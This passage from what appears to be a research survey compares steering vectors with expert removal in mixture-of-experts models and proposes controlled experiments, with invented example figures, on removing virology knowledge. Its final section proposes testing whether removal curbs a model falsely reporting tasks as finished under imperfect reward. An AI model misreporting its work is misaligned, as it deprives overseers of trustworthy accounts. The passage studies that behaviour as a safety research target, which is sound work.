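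Information in the routing needn't have much effect on the output. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, compared runs of the same model with and without a worked example in the prompt. They split the change in each layer's routed output into two parts:

$$\sum_i g'_i E_i(h') - \sum_i g_i E_i(h) = \underbrace{\sum_i (g'_i - g_i)E_i(h)}_{\text{routing}} + \underbrace{\sum_i g'_i\left(E_i(h') - E_i(h)\right)}_{\text{content}}$$

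Here $g_i$ and $h$ are the gate weights and hidden state without the example, and $g'_i$ and $h'$ are those with it. The routing part is the change in output from replacing $g_i$ with $g'_i$ while keeping $h$, and the content part is the further change from then replacing $h$ with $h'$. In seven models, the content part was 1.6 to 4.1 times as large as the routing part.

An experiment on three of the models added only the routing part to runs without the example. This changed the model's top choice for 3–4% of tokens, less than half the effect of the worked example. Random changes of the same size had 58–74% as much effect as the routing part, which means that much of its effect came from disturbing the model rather than pushing it in a particular direction. Direction mattered far more for the content part.

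These results favour changing what experts process over changing which experts run, but they cover only the routing changes that a worked example causes. Raising an expert's score to the top of the list is a much larger change, and could influence behaviour even if the model's own routing changes rarely do.

### Effect and selectivity

No direct comparison shows which approach affects truthfulness or factual editing more, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test SteerMoE on either. Steering vectors allow finer control because an experimenter can add a vector in any direction and at any strength, while expert selection can only recombine what the existing experts produce.

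Steering vectors and expert paths both have side effects that their labels don't indicate. A hallucination vector also changed the model's refusal behaviour, much as the expert path for nature made religious words more likely. Removing one language's experts has given the most selective result of either approach so far, and nobody seems to have tested a steering vector in the same way.

### Durability, cost and access

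A vector added while a model runs, like a change to router scores, is easy to remove because it doesn't change the weights. Preventative steering is an exception because it influences fine-tuning, so its effects stay in the weights. But Tang and colleagues didn't test whether those effects survive further training.

A developer who keeps control of the model may also want to reuse an intervention after further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors form within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining, and that early ones still steer the finished 7-billion-parameter assistant. The directions for some traits therefore remain usable after much further training.

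The evidence for lists of experts is less direct. Fayyaz and colleagues report that OLMoE's developers found routing settles within the first 1% of pretraining, especially in deeper layers. But *Router Drift Control* (2026) describes routing as so sensitive to small changes in computation that a model may route the same text differently when generating it and when learning from it, which causes problems in reinforcement learning. None of these studies tested a list of behaviour-linked experts from one version of a model on a later version.

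Computing either intervention takes little computation compared with training. SteerMoE needs only counts of which experts ran on the paired texts, and a basic steering vector needs only average hidden states. Finding the best layer and strength for the vector takes more computation. Zeng and colleagues report that a full search takes about 10 GPU-hours per trait. Choosing how many experts to change also takes repeated tests. Applying a fixed vector or changing the router scores adds almost no computation when the model runs, but RARE's correction in later layers needs an additional run without steering.

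Both approaches require access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only send prompts can't use either unless the provider offers it as a setting. Expert selection requires access to the router scores, and an ordinary steering vector requires access to the hidden states. RARE also requires the router's weights.

### The missing comparison between matched models

No published study appears to compare steering in dense and mixture-of-experts models matched in training data, computation and fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell whether experts make a model easier or harder to steer.

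The closest comparison is by Zeng and colleagues, who used the same persona-vector procedure on Qwen3-8B, a dense model, and gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model. For general traits, the average gain from steering was 21.4 points in Qwen3-8B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Changes in routing could have weakened the vectors in gpt-oss-20b, but the models also differ in developer, size and training. Zeng and colleagues suggest that later training had left gpt-oss-20b more strongly disposed towards some traits and against others. gpt-oss-20b also scored the replies from both models, including its own.

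*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) comes closer to matching the models' training, since it trained small dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same sample of web text. But it used an automated pipeline to compare how interpretable the models' hidden units are, and didn't steer the models. The models also weren't matched exactly, because the mixture-of-experts models used 180 million parameters per token and the dense one used 124 million.

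## Experiments that would test whether expert modularity gives control

One experiment on matched models could test all four claims and show whether the experts themselves contribute anything. It should start with knowledge rather than behaviour, because knowledge is easier to label and a developer can train a reference model on data that excludes it.

### Three models trained on the same data

The experiment needs three language models trained on the same text:

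1. A dense model.
2. A standard mixture-of-experts model, whose router learns freely which experts to use.
3. An assigned model with the same architecture as the second, in which labels send chosen subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity, to chosen experts and limit how much other parameters learn from that text.

All three models should have the same number of active parameters, which are the parameters used for each token. Under the rule in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), if each expert is an eighth the size of the dense model's feed-forward network, the mixture-of-experts models should run eight experts per token.

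Comparing the first and second models would show whether experts help by themselves, and comparing the second and third would show whether assignment helps. A fourth model, with a dense core and removable modules like GRAM's, would show whether assignment works as well without a router. The durability test also needs a reference model trained on data with the target subject filtered out.

Each model needs its own training settings, because a learning rate that works well for one may work poorly for another. Wang, Bhagia and Min tuned the learning rate separately for EMO and their standard model, but tried only values that differed by factors of ten.

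### Equal active parameters or equal total parameters

Models with the same number of active parameters need about the same amount of computation to train and run, so this comparison shows whether a developer with a fixed amount of computation gets more control by using experts. But the mixture-of-experts models have many more parameters in total, and spare capacity may itself help to keep functions apart, as it seemed to in the mask experiments on dense networks. Better control could therefore come from the models' size rather than from the division into experts.

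Giving both models equal total parameters would remove that explanation, but the dense model would then do far more computation per token. The choice also greatly affects ordinary performance, as Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) show in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*. One of their small mixture-of-experts designs had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 33.93 in its best run. A dense model with equal active parameters scored 34.49, slightly worse, while one with equal total parameters scored 29.36, much better. The larger dense model used about 93 times as much feed-forward computation per token.

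A mixture-of-experts model can match a dense model in both total parameters and total training computation if it is trained on more tokens. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Xuyang Li and colleagues, 2025) did this, and reused text to keep the amount of distinct data equal too. Models that used about 20% of their parameters per token then beat dense ones. Reusing text is a drawback in a test of control, because a model that uses a fifth of the computation per token needs about five times as many tokens, so it would also see the target material about five times as often.

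Comparing mixture-of-experts models with dense models that have equal active parameters is the better starting point. If the mixture-of-experts models are easier to control, a dense model with equal total parameters would help to show whether size explains the difference.

### Measures

Let $\Delta_T$ be the fall in accuracy on the target after an intervention, in percentage points, and $\Delta_C$ the fall on a matched control. Selectivity is the difference:

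$$S = \Delta_T - \Delta_C$$

The control should be a neighbouring subject that the developer wants to keep. Its questions should have the same format as the questions on the target subject, and the model should originally have answered both sets about equally well. For virology, the control could be human cell biology.

Other measures combine the same two quantities differently. *RAVEL* (2024) averages a score for changing the intended fact with a score for leaving other facts alone. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of an edit that should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak. If the two scores have equal weight, an intervention that does nothing scores 50%, because it leaves every other fact unchanged. *SteeringSafety* (2025) divides the intended effect by the side effects, which rewards tiny interventions. A 1-point effect with a 0.1-point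 side effect gets the same ratio as a 30-point effect with a 3-point side effect. Subtraction avoids both problems, but researchers should still report the two falls separately, because an intended fall of 30 points with a 20-point side effect gives the same selectivity as a fall of 10 points with no side effect.

For durability, the measure is the share of the lost ability that the model regains after a fixed amount of fine-tuning on the target subject:

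$$R = \frac{A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{removed}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy on the target, measured in the original model, after removal, and after fine-tuning. A lower $R$ means a more durable removal. The fine-tuning could use about half a million tokens, as GRAM's recovery test did. The filtered model should receive the same fine-tuning for comparison. If the removal barely worked, the denominator is close to zero and $R$ means little.

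The third measure concerns combination. If removing module $a$ causes a fall of $\Delta(a)$ on some test, and removing module $b$ causes a fall of $\Delta(b)$, the extra change from removing both is

$$I = \Delta(a,b) - \Delta(a) - \Delta(b)$$

An $I$ of zero means the effects add up. A positive value can mean that each module compensates for the loss of the other. A negative value may only mean that accuracy has already fallen to chance.

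Experiments also need to test general ability in each combination, because adding a module can reduce it. Roland and colleagues found this in a version of GRAM whose modules never ran on general stories during training. Its compute ratio on those stories was 0.98 with every module off, but 0.87 with one on.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose all three models correctly answer 60% of four-option virology questions and 60% of the control questions. The experimenter then removes the experts most active on virology from the standard model and the experts assigned to virology from the assigned model. The experimenter also removes an equal number of parameters from the dense model, choosing the neurons most active on virology. All the figures in the table are invented.

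| | Dense | Standard | Assigned | Filtered reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology after removal | 50% | 45% | 32% | 30% |
| Control after removal | 54% | 52% | 58% | 60% |
| Virology after fine-tuning | 59% | 56% | 39% | 37% |
| Selectivity $S$ (points) | 4 | 7 | 26 | 30 |
| Share regained $R$ | 90% | 73% | 25% | 23% |

In the assigned model, the virology score falls by 28 points and the control score by 2, so $S$ is 26. Fine-tuning restores 7 of the 28 points, so $R$ is 25%. The filtered model never had the virology knowledge, so its figures use the other models' starting score of 60%. It gains almost as large a share from fine-tuning, which suggests that most of the assigned model's gain is new learning. The standard model regains 11 of its 15 lost points, so most of its virology knowledge was still there.

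Suppose that removing the assigned virology experts lowers the score on general questions by 2 points, removing the cybersecurity experts also lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 9. Then $I$ is 5 points, and a developer who tested the modules one at a time would miss more than half of the drop.

### Controls

Removing any set of experts may do some damage, so the experimenter also has to remove random ones. As in the random-path tests, this shows how much of the effect comes from the choice of experts. If removing random experts from the assigned model lowered virology by 3 points and the control by 2, that 1-point difference would not depend on the choice, which would account for the other 25 of the 26 points of selectivity.

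But random experts are too easy a comparison, because many would rarely have run on the test prompts. A better comparison uses experts that run as often as the chosen ones and add outputs of similar size. The choice of comparison can change the result considerably. When Athmaram and colleagues steered a model towards religion, the probability of religious words was 3.7 times as high as with experts matched for frequency, and 6.6 times as high as with experts matched for output size. On a separate list of religious words, the figures were 7.4 and 1.5.

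Gate weights also need to stay fixed. Every promoted expert should get the same final weight, close to what a selected expert normally has. To remove an expert without changing the other experts' weights, the experimenter can replace its output with zeros instead of preventing the router from selecting it. Comparing the two methods shows how much the router's replacement expert compensates for the loss.

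Researchers should also test a well-tuned steering vector in the dense model. If they try 50 settings for the experts and one for the vector, they may find an advantage that comes only from the extra tuning. Both methods should get the same number of trials, on prompts that aren't used in the final test. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, varying the strength wherever a method allowed it, to see how side effects grew with the intended effect. Researchers could use the same approach to find the strength at which the vector lowers virology performance as much as removing the experts does, and then compare the damage to the control. They should also include a plain instruction in the prompt, because in the two dense models that Yang and colleagues tested, no steering method had a stronger effect than the prompting baseline without causing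 more side effects overall.

Researchers should score generated text as well as probabilities. Probabilities are more precise because they contain no sampling noise, but in the experiments on expert paths they rose several-fold while the text hardly changed. In tests of removal, multiple-choice questions could miss knowledge that remains if the model no longer picks the right option but still explains the subject when asked.

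Finally, researchers should register the expert assignments, the test questions and the results they expect before training. Otherwise they could find the expert that happened to hold virology after training and describe it as the one they had chosen. Registration also makes failed predictions visible. For example, Athmaram and colleagues registered a prediction that the concepts religion and astronomy would score higher on a measure of distinctiveness than two generic concepts, object and action, but religion and astronomy scored lower.

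Registration should cover the list of comparisons too. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, groups its comparisons in advance and applies Holm's correction, which sets stricter thresholds for larger groups.

### How many prompts and training runs

Suppose an intervention lowers accuracy from 50% to 40%, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. For separate sets of prompts before and after, the sample-size formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends becomes

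$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_2 = 0.4$, the formula gives about 385 prompts per arm. A slightly more cautious version gives 388, so roughly 390 is a sensible target.

That number is enough to detect one fall, but measuring selectivity requires comparing two falls. Detecting a selectivity of 10 points would take about 780 prompts in each group if all four measurements used separate prompts.

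Using the same prompts before and after is much more efficient, because only prompts on which the result changes show which version is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an approximation for the smallest difference that such a test can reliably detect:

$$\delta = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{changed}}}{n}}$$

If 20% of the answers change between right and wrong, about 160 prompts are enough to detect a 10-point fall in accuracy. Detecting a fall that is 10 points larger on target prompts than on control prompts would take about 235 of each, if 10% of the control answers change.

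Showing that the control is unharmed takes more data, because a test with few prompts can miss real damage. The researchers should choose the largest fall they would tolerate, say 3 points, and run an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a larger change. If 10% of the control answers change and there is no real fall, this takes about 950 prompts.

These numbers hold only if the prompts are independent. Answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the margin of error in one reading test.

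Each model in the control experiment should be trained at least three times, because more prompts can't replace more training runs. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained each of five designs three times, and the perplexity of one design ranged from 33.93 to 34.37. That 0.44-point difference is most of the 0.56 points by which the design's best run beat the dense model with equal active parameters. The developer should assign virology to different experts in each run of the assigned model. If the effect of removing experts follows the assignment, the developer's choice must have determined where the knowledge went.

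### Results for and against each claim

The thresholds in the table are suggestions, and researchers would need to register their own.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Removing under 5% of the experts eliminates most of the target ability, and removing matched experts doesn't | The ability mostly survives, or matched experts matter just as much |
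| Assignability | Removing the registered experts has this effect in every run | Other experts matter more, or the important ones change unpredictably between runs |
| Selectivity | The target falls by at least 10 points, and the test rules out a fall of more than 3 in the control | The control falls nearly as much as the target |
| Durability | After fine-tuning, the model regains about the same share as the filtered model | It regains a much larger share |

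The rest of the model can compensate for removed experts, so a negative result for localisation applies only to the groups of experts the researchers removed. The test should therefore remove progressively larger groups.

An assigned model could pass all four tests even if experts are unnecessary. If the dense core with modules did equally well, the success would be due to assignment rather than to the experts. If a tuned steering vector in the dense model were as selective, the experts' main advantage would be durability, which matters most when the weights are public.

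### What researchers can test now

Researchers could run part of the experiment without training new models, because Wang, Bhagia and Min have released a dense model, a standard mixture-of-experts model and EMO, all trained on the same 130 billion tokens with about 1 billion active parameters. Researchers could use these models to run the deletion test that the EMO paper left out. They could also remove two subjects' experts together and fine-tune the models afterwards. The released evaluation code can already select experts at random, but researchers would need to write the matched controls.

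These models are weak, which limits what the test can show. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the dense model scores 33.0%, the standard model 37.5% and EMO 38.1%. The dense model can't fall by 10 points on average, because it is only 8 points above guessing. Prediction error on unseen medical text would be a more sensitive measure. The versions of EMO and the standard model trained on 1 trillion tokens are stronger, but the release includes no dense model trained on as many tokens.

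For the comparison at equal total parameters, researchers could use the dense and mixture-of-experts models that Li and colleagues have released.

Testing assignability requires a new model, because nobody chose EMO's groups before training. The full durability test also requires a new filtered model. Both new models could have the same size and training data as the 130-billion-token models, so that the existing models could be used for comparison.

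### Testing behaviours in long tasks

A behaviour such as falsely reporting that a task is finished is harder to test. The released models trained on 130 billion tokens are too weak for this experiment, because they solve only 3–5% of school mathematics problems. It would need larger models with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and the assigned experts would have to keep their roles through both.

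The tasks must also provide reliable labels. In a programming task, for example, researchers can check the log to see whether the model ran the tests it reported running. They should count false reports only in runs where the model had something to report, since a model too damaged to finish any work would otherwise be counted as honest. Truthful reports after equally long and difficult work could serve as a matched control.

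Experiments on rare behaviours need many tasks. Detecting a fall in false reports from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 independent tasks per arm. Repeating a few tasks many times is a poor substitute. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes a study that ran 36 programming tasks 13 times each. Repeated runs of the same task gave such similar results that the 468 pairs of runs for each model were only as informative as 38 to 195 independent pairs, depending on the model and the outcome.

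Side effects are also harder to anticipate for behaviours than for subjects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three dense models. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others on average, while random directions had almost no effect. A single matched control would miss most such changes. But the study needed about 128,000 short replies per model, and running that many long tasks would be impractical. One solution is to screen many behaviours with short prompts, then test the most affected ones in long tasks.

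To test whether the removal lasts, the researchers should remove the assigned experts and continue reinforcement learning with the original, imperfect reward. A better reference than data filtering is a model trained on tasks where the developer can check every outcome, then given the same further training with the imperfect reward, because filtering data can't provide a reference for a behaviour learned from rewards. If false reports return much faster in the edited model than they appear in the reference, the removal left much of the behaviour in place.
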